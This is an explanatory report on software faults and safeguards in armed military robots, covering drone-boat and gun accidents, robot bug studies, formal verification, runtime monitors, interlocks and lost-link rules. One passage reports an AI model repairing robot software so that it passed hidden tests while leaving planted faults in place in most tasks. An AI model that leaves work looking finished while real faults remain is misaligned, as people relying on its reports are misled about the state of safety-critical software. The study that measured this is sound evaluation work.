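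The US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of a California marina for a test. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. Another crew rescued him, and he was not seriously injured. The responsible Navy command told DefenseScoop that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command.

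Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2026), gives a fuller account. The boat was a GARC, a small craft built by BlackSea Technologies, and it was running autonomy software from L3Harris. Its crew had put the engine in neutral and switched autonomy off for the tow. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do while tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side, capsized the towboat and turned back towards it.

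Manson reports that investigators called this a "fat-finger mistake". It was a mistake, but a single mistaken message should not be able to make a boat under tow drive itself. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the boat. The Navy seems to have seen a design problem too, since it added a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of each boat's current mode. Disabling a lock should not by itself switch on the mode it blocks, and Manson's account does not explain what did.

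In the second accident, in July, a boat made by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats from a video of the collision. Stalling after a fault is harmless in an empty sea, but less so in the path of other robots. None of the reports explains why the second boat failed to steer around the first.

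Reuters, which obtained the video, reported in August 2025 that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The problems included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies. This explanation rests on one unnamed person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The company defended its software and, according to Manson, said the operator on the dock did not work for it.

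### A gun accident first blamed on software

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister described the sequence to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The crews had set them to manual, a mode in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. The gun on the far right stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. When its crew fired it again, it swung all the way to the left and sent a burst of 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns.

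Within days ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported suspicions of a software fault. Its main source was Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence guns in the 1990s. He had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, and once it knocked down the poles put up to restrain it. He had also heard that the gun's original maker, Oerlikon, had warned against making it fully automatic. Jim O'Halloran, a specialist from the defence publisher Jane's, disagreed. He suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

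The army's board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, though a different one from O'Halloran's. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type turned out to have sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign. The police reached the same conclusion, and Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that both investigations had ruled out a software fault.

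The mechanical explanation is much stronger. Sheared pins in a fifth of the guns are physical evidence, whereas Young's observations came from trials of automatic control a decade earlier, and this gun was on manual. Two days earlier in the same exercise, another battery had fired hundreds of rounds from each of its eight guns without trouble, but that is weak evidence against a fault in a part that wears. Reliability engineering handles this kind of failure well. Regular inspection of the pins might well have found the damage.

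Lekota did not explain in his statement why the clamp failed to hold the gun. Young told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, blocks that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, had apparently not been in place. The end-stops would have mattered whichever part failed. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (January 2008) described the inquiry's report as complete but unpublished. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLA REPORT*, an opposition politician was still demanding its release under a later minister. The public therefore knows the findings mainly from officials' summaries.

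### Where software faults cluster

Armies publish little about faults in their robots, so most of the systematic evidence comes from civilian software that anyone can inspect. Much of that software uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free framework that lets separate programs, such as those for steering and vision, exchange messages.

Settings cause a large share of software faults. Tuzikov (2026), in *RoboBugBench*, collected 33 real defects in a ROS navigation system. Of these, 18 were in the handling of settings while the robot runs, and 17 came from values that the program failed to check. In one, setting a certain value to zero made the program divide by zero. The defects were chosen partly because they could be reproduced in simulation, so these shares may not be representative. But research on drones has found similar problems. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis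 of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises an earlier study of 569 autopilot bugs, whose classes include wrong limits, missing or misused settings, wrong formulas and mismatches between hardware and software.

Faults also arise in the connections between programs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, searched 1,402 bug reports from ten projects and found 364 faults in the way components worked with each other, with the hardware or with the surroundings. That is about a quarter, and probably an underestimate, since they searched by keyword. In about a fifth of the 121 faults they studied closely, developers had connected the programs wrongly. A typing error in the name of a message channel, for example, can leave a program waiting for data that never comes. They also cite a robot whose control program crashed when a user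 cancelled a task. The robot then kept moving even though it had hit an obstacle.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an operating fleet of 96 robots. Of 30 fault incidents, 19 began with a computer or network problem and nine with broken hardware. Researchers have not focused on these faults. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing, of which 43 cover simulation but only seven cover integration testing, which checks whether components work together.

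### Why they are hard to reproduce

To repair a fault, a programmer usually begins by making it happen again. A programmer can easily reproduce a rounding error by leaving the computer on for 100 hours, but may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce a timing fault.

In ROS 2, the current version of the framework, programs send messages whenever they are ready, and the order of events depends partly on how busy the computer is. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can therefore behave differently on two runs with identical inputs. In the example robot, the gun controller might process the loss of the link before the last fire command on one run and after it on the next. Simulators add further variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites evidence that merely repeating a self-driving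 test can turn a pass into a fail.

Correct robot software can fail when its computer is overloaded. Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) found this while assembling 236 repair tasks from real robot software for *Robo-SWE*. When they ran 14 tasks at once on a computer with 12 processor cores, the developers' own correct repairs failed the tests on 15 of the ROS 2 tasks. Eleven of those 15 passed when the computer was lightly loaded. This is worrying for a military robot, whose computer is likely to be busiest when there are many people and vehicles around it.

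Suppose a timing fault makes the example robot fail on one run in 200. A programmer who repeats the run 20 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.995^20), and needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance. Even after a repair that did nothing, 20 runs in a row would succeed about nine times out of ten.

Researchers are trying to make runs repeatable. Huang and colleagues make each program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports identical simulation results on different processors. Repeatability helps once a failure has occurred in simulation, but a simulation that always runs events in the same order may never reach the order that caused trouble in the field.

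Investigators sometimes have only measurements from the failed robot. In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) gave four AI models measurements from simulated robots with planted faults. Each case was chosen so that only one of the listed causes fitted the measurements. The models identified the right cause in 27 to 38 of 94 cases. When Dan also gave them a simulator's predictions for each possible cause, they identified it in 89 to 94. An army would do well to keep a simulator in which it can plant suspected faults to help explain its accidents.

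Some faults, which Dan calls quiet faults, cause no failure until a second fault is present. In one example, a simulated robot's steering setting is ten times too low, and the robot lacks a speed cap that should slow it in turns. The low setting alone makes the robot fail six of 21 test missions, the missing cap alone causes no failures, and the two together make it fail 16. Someone who corrects the steering will see the robot pass every mission and may never learn that the cap is missing.

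When Dan asked AI models to repair the software, the robot often passed its tests with faults still in place. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 50 tasks, each with two planted faults. The robot passed every hidden test in 49 of them, but the model removed both faults in only 17. More than half of the faults it left were numbers whose correct values were not in the documentation. The instructions had asked for minimal repairs. Without that request, the model removed both faults in 24 of the 50 tasks.

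Faults in safety features are especially likely to go unnoticed, because a speed cap, a timeout or a runtime monitor (a separate program that overrides the main one if the main one breaks a limit) may go months without being triggered. The test team has to crash the example robot's driving program to find out whether the gun locks when that happens.

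## Keeping a software fault from causing harm

Developers never find every fault, so a designer also has to limit the harm that the remaining ones can do. Precise requirements, coding rules, automatic checks and mathematical proof reduce the number of faults. To limit the harm from the rest, the designer can add barriers between programs, monitors that can overrule the main software, and physical locks on the gun. These defences are listed roughly in the order a designer meets them, and the later ones matter most on an armed robot because they can still work after the earlier ones have failed.

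### Requirements, coding rules and automatic checks

Nobody can check software against a vague requirement. Chur and colleagues use the example of a restaurant robot. One requirement limits its speed to 0.8 metres a second, which a tester can measure. Another is that the robot shall not crash into people, with no distance, speed or reaction time to test against. For the armed example robot, a usable requirement might read: "The driving program shall not turn the hull faster than 2 degrees a second until the gun controller confirms that the gun is locked." This addresses the hazard of the robot turning for home in the middle of a burst. The exact wording also makes it easier to notice that someone must decide what the robot should do if the confirmation never arrives.

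Coding rules ban constructions that programmers often get wrong. MISRA C, a set of rules that began in the car industry, forbids functions that call themselves and programs that request more memory while running, because either can use up the memory at an unpredictable moment. Automatic code analysis searches the code, without running it, for mistakes such as a division by zero or a number too large for the memory set aside for it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a tool called Infer that Facebook ran on every change its programmers made, in under ten minutes each time. To run that fast, Infer rules out only a few kinds of mistake. Slower tools can replace some testing. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that engineers at Dassault Aviation used one on the flight-control software of a business jet and saved about a person-month per release. But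 no such tool can detect that somebody entered a weight of 400 kilograms for a robot that weighs 440.

### What HACMS proved

In a formal proof, engineers treat the program as a mathematical object and show that a statement about it holds for every possible input. A computer checks each step. A proof can cover every radio message anyone could send, rather than only the thousand tried in a test.

The best-known military trial of this approach is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2012. The programme first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. As Fisher and colleagues report, the attackers connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's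 software, writing about 80,000 lines with tools designed for the purpose, and proved three things about it:

- The software never reads or writes memory that it should not touch. Many attacks depend on making a program do exactly that.
- The quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- The motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter.

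The third statement is weaker than it sounds, because "eventually" sets no time limit and a jammed message never reaches the quadcopter. Still, even with another six weeks and all the source code, the attackers could not break in by radio this time.

Designers can rarely rewrite everything, so the researchers next tested how well they could separate good software from bad. They used seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. One partition of the quadcopter's mission computer held the proved code, including all communication with the ground. Another held Linux and an ordinary camera application. The researchers gave the attackers full administrator control of the Linux partition during a flight. The attackers destroyed the camera application but changed nothing essential to flight. They also failed to escape their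 partition on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot aboard, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

On the example robot, the camera software should run in its own partition because it is large and hard to predict. If it crashed, the driving program and the gun controller would keep running. Separation doesn't make the marks more accurate, though, so the camera software can still put a correctly formatted mark on a farmer.

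### What the proofs left out

DARPA's *HACMS* describes the protected helicopter as "yet to be successfully hacked", and DARPA (2025) claims that its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all existing and future defence systems. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the laboratory that led the attacking team, is more reserved. It calls the security unprecedented against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained. The team found a way past one aircraft's geofence, a software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly.

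Both accounts can be true, since Draper does not name the aircraft and crossing a boundary is different from taking over the controls. Draper's account is more useful to someone who has to approve a robot, because the weakness in both of its examples was in the specification, and code can be proved to match a specification even when the specification is bad.

HACMS also had a limited threat model. The researchers assumed that the hardware was correct, and for most of the programme they ruled out physical access, which is the first thing an enemy gains by capturing a robot. They excluded much of communications security as well. In the last stage they tested two attacks from inside, one by a disloyal mechanic and one through a camera that arrived with malicious software already installed. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone.

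Tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code for a processor, show how much a proof of correctness can help. John Regehr's group fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, whose designer had proved it correct, but these lay in a part that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's model of the hardware. In the proved part, after six years of processor time, the group found none of the errors that it found in every other compiler.

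### Cheaper proofs since 2025

Proving software correct used to take a great deal of work. The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing some 10,000 lines of code and 11 more proving them correct. Each type of processor then needs further work, but this has become much easier. According to a talk at the seL4 Summit (2025), the share of Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops these proofs, announced in August that it had proved that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops one program from obtaining another's data without permission. In June it had proved the correctness of a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks in real time, though so far only on RISC-V processors. Robots need this version because camera software that uses too much processor time can delay the brakes without accessing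 the driving program's memory.

The use of seL4 in military robots is at the prototype stage. In a simulation that included real hardware, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission on seL4. At the seL4 Summit (2026), one company presented seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers throw into buildings. Another company described a proof of concept for Army ground vehicles that use ROS 2.

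AI has lowered the cost of verification much faster. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reported that a system for proving theorems about real software succeeded 54% of the time in one set of tests. By October, Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors only at chosen entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

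*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) went beyond crashes and proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has its main security properties. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a small program checks them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the code should do and how the processor behaves, and a mistake there would lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. It could soon be practical for an army to prove far more of a robot's software, but somebody would still have to describe the robot's physical behaviour correctly, including how well it brakes in mud.

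### Spare copies and separately written versions

The Ariane 5 rocket that veered off course in 1996 carried a spare guidance computer, but the spare ran the same program as the main one and had failed on the same oversized number a fraction of a second earlier. One remedy for such shared faults is to have several teams write the program separately, then run all the versions together and use the output most of them agree on. How much this helps depends on how often the versions fail on the same input.

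John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. The programmers worked separately but apparently found the same parts of the problem hard.

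Supporters of diverse versions replied in two ways. Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed the method, objected to how the students had worked. With Michael Lyu and Werner Schütz, he described in *In Search of Effective Diversity* (1988) how six teams wrote an automatic-landing program in six languages under stricter rules and produced few shared faults. Les Hatton accepted the 1986 data. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), he argued that several versions can still be the better buy. The published counts support him:

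| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One average version | 700 |
| Majority of three versions, as measured | 37 |
| Majority of three versions, if failures were independent | 1 |

A vote among three versions would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. That is a worthwhile improvement, but a designer who assumed the versions failed independently would have predicted a factor of more than 600. Three versions also share any mistake in the requirements. If the example robot is required to turn for home as soon as the link drops, three separately written driving programs will all vote to turn the hull, even while the gun is firing.

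Writing three complete driving programs costs nearly three times as much as writing one. On most robots, the money is better spent on a second, far simpler program that does a different job.

### A runtime monitor for the example robot

That second program is the runtime monitor. On the example robot it runs on its own small computer, with its own power supply and sensors. It plans no routes and recognises no targets, so a few hundred lines may be enough, and engineers can prove a program of that size correct. Twenty times a second it goes through the same steps:

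1. It reads its sensors and works out how far the robot would travel before stopping.
2. It compares the results with a short list of limits.
3. If the robot has broken a limit, it opens a relay that disconnects the driving program from the tracks, or one that cuts the gun's firing circuit, or both.
4. It records what happened and keeps control until a person resets it.

| Limit | What the monitor uses | What it does |
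|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 5 m/s | Its own sensors on the tracks | Brakes |
| The robot can stop inside the permitted area | Its own position sensor, and the speed | Brakes |
| The hull turns at most 2 degrees a second while the gun is unlocked | A gyroscope | Locks the gun |
| The operator's picture is at most 0.7 seconds old | The time stamped on each picture | Locks the gun |
| The driving program sends a signal every 0.1 seconds | A timer | Brakes and locks the gun |

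The second limit depends on an assumption about the brakes. At 5 m/s, with brakes that slow the robot by 2.5 m/s every second, the stopping distance is 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds another metre, so the monitor brakes 6 metres before the boundary. In wet mud the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 m/s every second. The robot then needs 13.5 metres and slides 7.5 metres past the boundary, even though the monitor works as specified. Draper's team exploited the same kind of error when they crashed the ground vehicle. A careful designer calculates the stopping distance for the worst ground on which the army will drive the robot, and accepts that the monitor will brake early on dry roads.

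Several robots already carry monitors. Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with one that warns of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the engineers proved the monitor's code correct but relied on randomised tests to check that it would not crash or use too much time and memory. A warning is enough only if someone has time to act on it, but the HACMS geofence overrode the other software, as the example robot's monitor does.

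Monitors can also reject valid commands that would be dangerous at the time. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the usual protocols between drones and ground stations don't account for misuse by an enemy or an unskilled pilot. A check like this might have stopped the Navy boat that was under tow when a mistaken message allowed it to drive itself.

A monitor may stop the robot for no reason. In a six-hour mission it makes 432,000 checks, and if one in a million goes wrong because of a stray sensor reading, the chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − exp(−0.432), or 35%. Soldiers whose robot halts in the open in about one mission in three will soon find a way to disable the monitor. The designer can require three bad readings in a row, which removes nearly all stray ones but delays a stop by a tenth of a second, during which a robot at full speed travels half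 a metre. This doesn't help when a sensor is stuck, because it gives the same wrong reading every time.

The monitor can also fail by doing nothing when the robot breaks a limit. The worst case is a monitor that has crashed, because on an uneventful mission nobody can tell it from a working one. The relays should close only while the monitor keeps sending them a pulse, so that a crash locks the gun and stops the robot. The pulse has to come from the same loop of code that makes the checks. If a separate timer produces it, the pulses may continue after the checks have stopped.

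### Interlocks on the gun

The case for physical interlocks rests partly on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had reused software from an older model but left out that model's hardware interlocks, as Leveson and Turner describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). A similar software fault in the older model had only blown fuses.

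The example robot's two relays close for any well-formed fire command, even one from faulty software. A steel pin through the firing mechanism would still stop the gun from firing, but a soldier must pull it out before the mission, so it protects people only while they load, repair or tow the robot. Steel end-stops stay in place and keep the gun from swinging round towards its own side, as a gun did at Lohatla. However, they limit the gun's direction only relative to the hull, so when the robot turns for home, the permitted arc turns with it. The designer therefore also needs the monitor's limit on turning.

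### Whether to stop or carry on

When a safeguard detects a fault, it can shut the faulty part down, which engineers call failing silent, or keep it running with reduced abilities. The gun on the example robot should fail silent, because nobody can undo a burst of fire and soldiers can usually shoot instead. Two computers that compare their results are enough for this, because the gun can lock whenever they disagree, without anyone working out which one is right.

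Steering is different because a moving vehicle may have no safe state to switch to. A drone that shuts down its flight controls can fall on people below, and the Navy's stalled boat was in another boat's path. The example robot can usually brake, but if it stops on a level crossing or under fire, it needs a way to keep moving. With three computers, two can outvote one that breaks, but voting doesn't help if the program they all run has a fault. A cheaper design has a backup program that can only drive at walking pace and steer where the operator points. Designers have to decide separately where the robot should go if it loses contact with the operator.

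Some weapons also need to keep working after a fault. The Patriot battery at Dhahran in effect failed silent when it did not fire at an incoming missile, and soldiers died. Where a weapon is the only protection against such a missile, its designers have to weigh the risk of failing to fire against the risk of firing wrongly.

### Telling a real safeguard from a nominal one

A reviewer can start by listing everything the safeguard shares with the software it guards: power supply, processor, sensors, clock and requirements. If the monitor takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the driving program, one false signal gives both the wrong position. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. It lists the evidence expected of an autonomous robot,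 including tests that demonstrate that the AI and the safety system are independent. It also discusses a robot that inspects rooms containing radioactive material and has a separate safety program that engineers verify formally.

The next step is fault injection, which means breaking things on purpose and watching what happens. On the example robot, with blank ammunition and nobody nearby, the tests might include these:

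| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Kill the driving program at full speed | The brakes come on within 0.2 seconds and the gun locks |
| Make the driving program repeat its last command for ever | The robot stops inside the permitted area, although signals keep arriving |
| Hold one speed sensor at zero | The monitor notices that the two tracks disagree, and brakes |
| Cut the monitor's power | The robot stops and the gun locks |
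| Bridge the contacts of one firing relay | A self-test reports it before the next mission |

Engineers should plant faults in the real vehicle as well as in simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its monitors detected the planted faults, but the physical arm had limitations that did not appear in simulation, where the robot had seemed to meet its requirements. Even if a robot passes every test, the results cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant. Estimating how often it will fail in service requires statistical testing.

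Finally, the reviewer should ask a mechanic how to turn the safeguard off. There will be a way, because nobody can repair a robot that brakes whenever its cover is open. The bypass should require a physical key, stay visible on the operator's screen, keep the gun locked and end when the robot restarts. Someone has to repeat the check after every software update, since a new version can accidentally change a limit or drop the monitor's pulse.

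Suppliers may also believe they have a safeguard they lack. Draper found that non-experts using the HACMS tools sometimes overestimated the tools' guarantees and built insecure systems as a result. If a supplier describes its software as "formally verified", the reviewer should ask which program the proof covers, exactly what it proves, and what it assumes about the hardware, the brakes and the ground.

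## Deciding what the robot does when it loses contact

When a robot loses its link to the operator, it can only follow instructions it already has. It can stop, go back, carry on with its task, or carry on and use its weapon. Designers have to choose among these early, because robots on a battlefield often lose contact.

### Why links fail

Hills, walls and trees block radio signals, and driving back a few metres often restores them. A jammer drowns the signal in noise over a whole area. A bullet or a low branch can break off the aerial, and then moving the robot doesn't help. If a satellite service breaks down or its owner restricts it, every robot that depends on it loses contact at the same time. The robot's radio gives some clue to the cause. A blocked signal fades, while jamming usually produces strong reception with no readable messages.

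Ground robots have more trouble keeping contact than drones because they sit low among obstacles. Ukrainian forces used them for more than 9,000 supply missions in March 2026 alone. That spring, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called communication their "most important and most difficult issue", according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. He said that a robot without its link either stops or enters an uncontrolled state, and is exposed in both cases.

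Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb disposal technician who drove a Talon robot daily in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that he regularly lost contact with the robot, especially behind buildings and in ditches. Lost contact was his team's most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

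Beskrestnov and Rivero speak from experience, but neither gives a count. Rivero also writes that Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots Ukraine loses. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions drones and rough ground keep robots from arriving four times out of five. Communication could still be the main weakness, because a robot that stops when it loses its signal is an easy target, and its unit would probably record the loss as a drone strike.

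### Stop, go back or carry on

Each instruction suits some situations and invites a particular failure in others.

| Instruction | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and lock the gun | The gap is short and friendly troops are near | An enemy walks up and takes the robot |
| Go back | The way out was safe | The enemy mines the route, or friendly soldiers have moved onto it |
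| Carry on with the gun locked | The route is simple and the delivery is urgent | Nobody can call the robot off when plans change |
| Carry on and use the gun | The operator has already picked out an enemy position | The robot relies on its own situation assessment and shoots the wrong people |

Suppose the example robot loses its link in 20% of missions, or 100 times in 500 missions. If the army then loses 30% of the robots that stop and 10% of those that turn back, it would lose 30 robots if they all stopped and 10 if they all turned back.

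The 10% loss rate on the way back depends on the enemy as well as on the robot. An enemy who notices that robots drive home in their own tracks can mine those tracks. If losses on the way back then rise above 30%, stopping becomes the better choice. A planner can reduce this risk by loading three routes home and having the robot pick one at random, so that an enemy who can mine only one route catches about a third of the robots. This works only where a tracked vehicle can drive all three routes.

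It may be better to wait a little before turning back. Suppose 60 of 100 lost links recover within two minutes, and the army loses two robots while they wait. Of the 98 left, about 59 regain contact and continue their missions. The other 39 turn back, and at a 10% loss rate the army loses about four of them. That is about six in total, instead of the ten it would lose if all 100 turned back immediately. However, the links that stay down are more likely to be jammed, with an enemy nearby. If the army loses 20% of those 39 robots instead, the total is about ten again, and the only gain from waiting is the 59 or so missions that continue.

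For the example robot, a reasonable set of instructions would replace the original one, which was to turn for home as soon as the link dropped:

1. After half a second without a valid message, lock the gun.
2. Brake, and wait for two minutes.
3. Drive back to the last place where the signal was strong, if it is within 100 metres.
4. If there is still no contact, take one of the routes home.
5. If the way is blocked, stop with the gun locked.

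If the robot locks the gun first, the hull can't swing round in the middle of a burst. The robot also has to throw away old commands when contact returns, or a fire command that waited in the radio for two minutes could reach the gun. The operator should have to unlock the gun again after looking at a fresh picture.

Designers need recordings of real gaps in contact, from the kind of terrain where the army will use the robot, to support the half-second limit. A wall blocks every message until the robot has passed it, so half-second gaps are far more common than they would be if messages were lost only at random. If the operator's unit sends 20 messages a second and interference destroys one in ten at random, the chance of losing a given ten in a row is only one in ten billion.

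The right instructions depend on the mission. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should keep moving towards its own lines, and a robot on a level crossing should not wait there for two minutes. The operator should therefore be able to change the instructions before the robot sets out, and the control screen should show which ones are active.

### The Fire Scout that flew the wrong way

A robot instructed to return to base when it loses contact may not do so if the program that carries out the instruction has a fault. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter about seven metres long, from Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, FlightGlobal reported. The helicopter should have flown back to base, but it flew 23 miles north and north-west, into the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said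 it was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

The Fire Scout's operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. The Navy then restricted Fire Scout flights and said it had found a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that the software error combined with something a user did. Commander Danny Hernandez said the automatic return "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, citing The New York Times.

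The automatic return failed but the second ground station worked, which suggests that the helicopter's radio was sound and that at least part of the problem was on the ground. Like other safety features, the return program seldom runs on ordinary flights, so a test team has to cut the link on purpose at awkward moments, such as when the example robot is reversing, turning, crossing a ditch or firing blanks.

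### What the robot may attack without a link

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 included a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, the example robot could in principle keep firing at a machine-gun post its operator had selected before the link dropped, but not at a second post its camera software found afterwards.

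That sentence is missing from the 2023 version, but other provisions keep most of the limit. If the example robot started choosing its own targets whenever the link failed, it would have an autonomous mode. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that a weapon with such a mode now needs senior review.

One exception to the review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, such as attacking drones. A robot that has lost its link probably could not rely on this exception, because the operator must be able to intervene. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

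The Department of Defense also requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or get further input from an operator. A robot without a link can't get that input, so it has to break off. The old lost-link rule was still more useful to engineers, who could test it by disconnecting the antenna. Just Security described the revision still pending in July 2026 as an opportunity to tighten the directive's definitions. The revision would also be a good opportunity to restore the lost-link rule.

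Locking the example robot's gun is stricter than either version requires, but a target that was lawful when the operator selected it may not remain lawful. The Lowy Institute reports that three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. The robot's operator could see them surrender, but a robot that had lost its link might have kept firing at the position.

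### "Last mile" autonomy as an answer to jamming

Ukrainian manufacturers sell software that guides an attack drone over the last stretch to its target if jamming cuts the link. TAF Drones, for example, advertises a module that keeps a drone on target after it loses communication. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes such software as a fail-safe that lets a mission succeed despite interference.

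The argument for continuing an attack after losing contact is strongest when the operator has already chosen the target and little time remains. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from a truck and flies at 25 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover only 30 metres in that time, so the operator's last view of the scene is still useful. The drone also has no harmless alternative, since it will come down somewhere with its explosives aboard. These points apply much less to the example robot, which can stop safely in most places. If it spent ten minutes driving to its target, the same person could have walked 900 metres.

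The main objection is that the enemy controls the jammer, so he can choose when the drone loses its supervision and can first put a decoy, or a bus full of civilians, near the truck. Wood and colleagues expect mostly problems of reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. They question whether the 800,000 images used to train a South Korean anti-tank missile are enough, since they would make less than ten hours of film. Running time is a poor measure, because carefully chosen still pictures can vary far more than ten hours of film, but it is fair to ask any supplier whether its training images are enough.

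Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban seems to allow a drone that homes in on the truck its operator marked, but it would cover one that loses sight of the truck and picks another vehicle. A buyer should press the supplier on what the drone does after it loses its target. Last-mile guidance is defensible if the drone attacks only the marked target, has only seconds to do so, and turns away or disarms itself when it loses track.

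### The Starlink restrictions of October 2026

Many Ukrainian robots use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because it is harder to jam from the ground than an ordinary radio. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units began losing connections on Starshield, the version for governments and armed forces. Terminals stayed connected until they moved too fast. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) described the network as partially disabled, which is more accurate than "outage", the term used in news reports.

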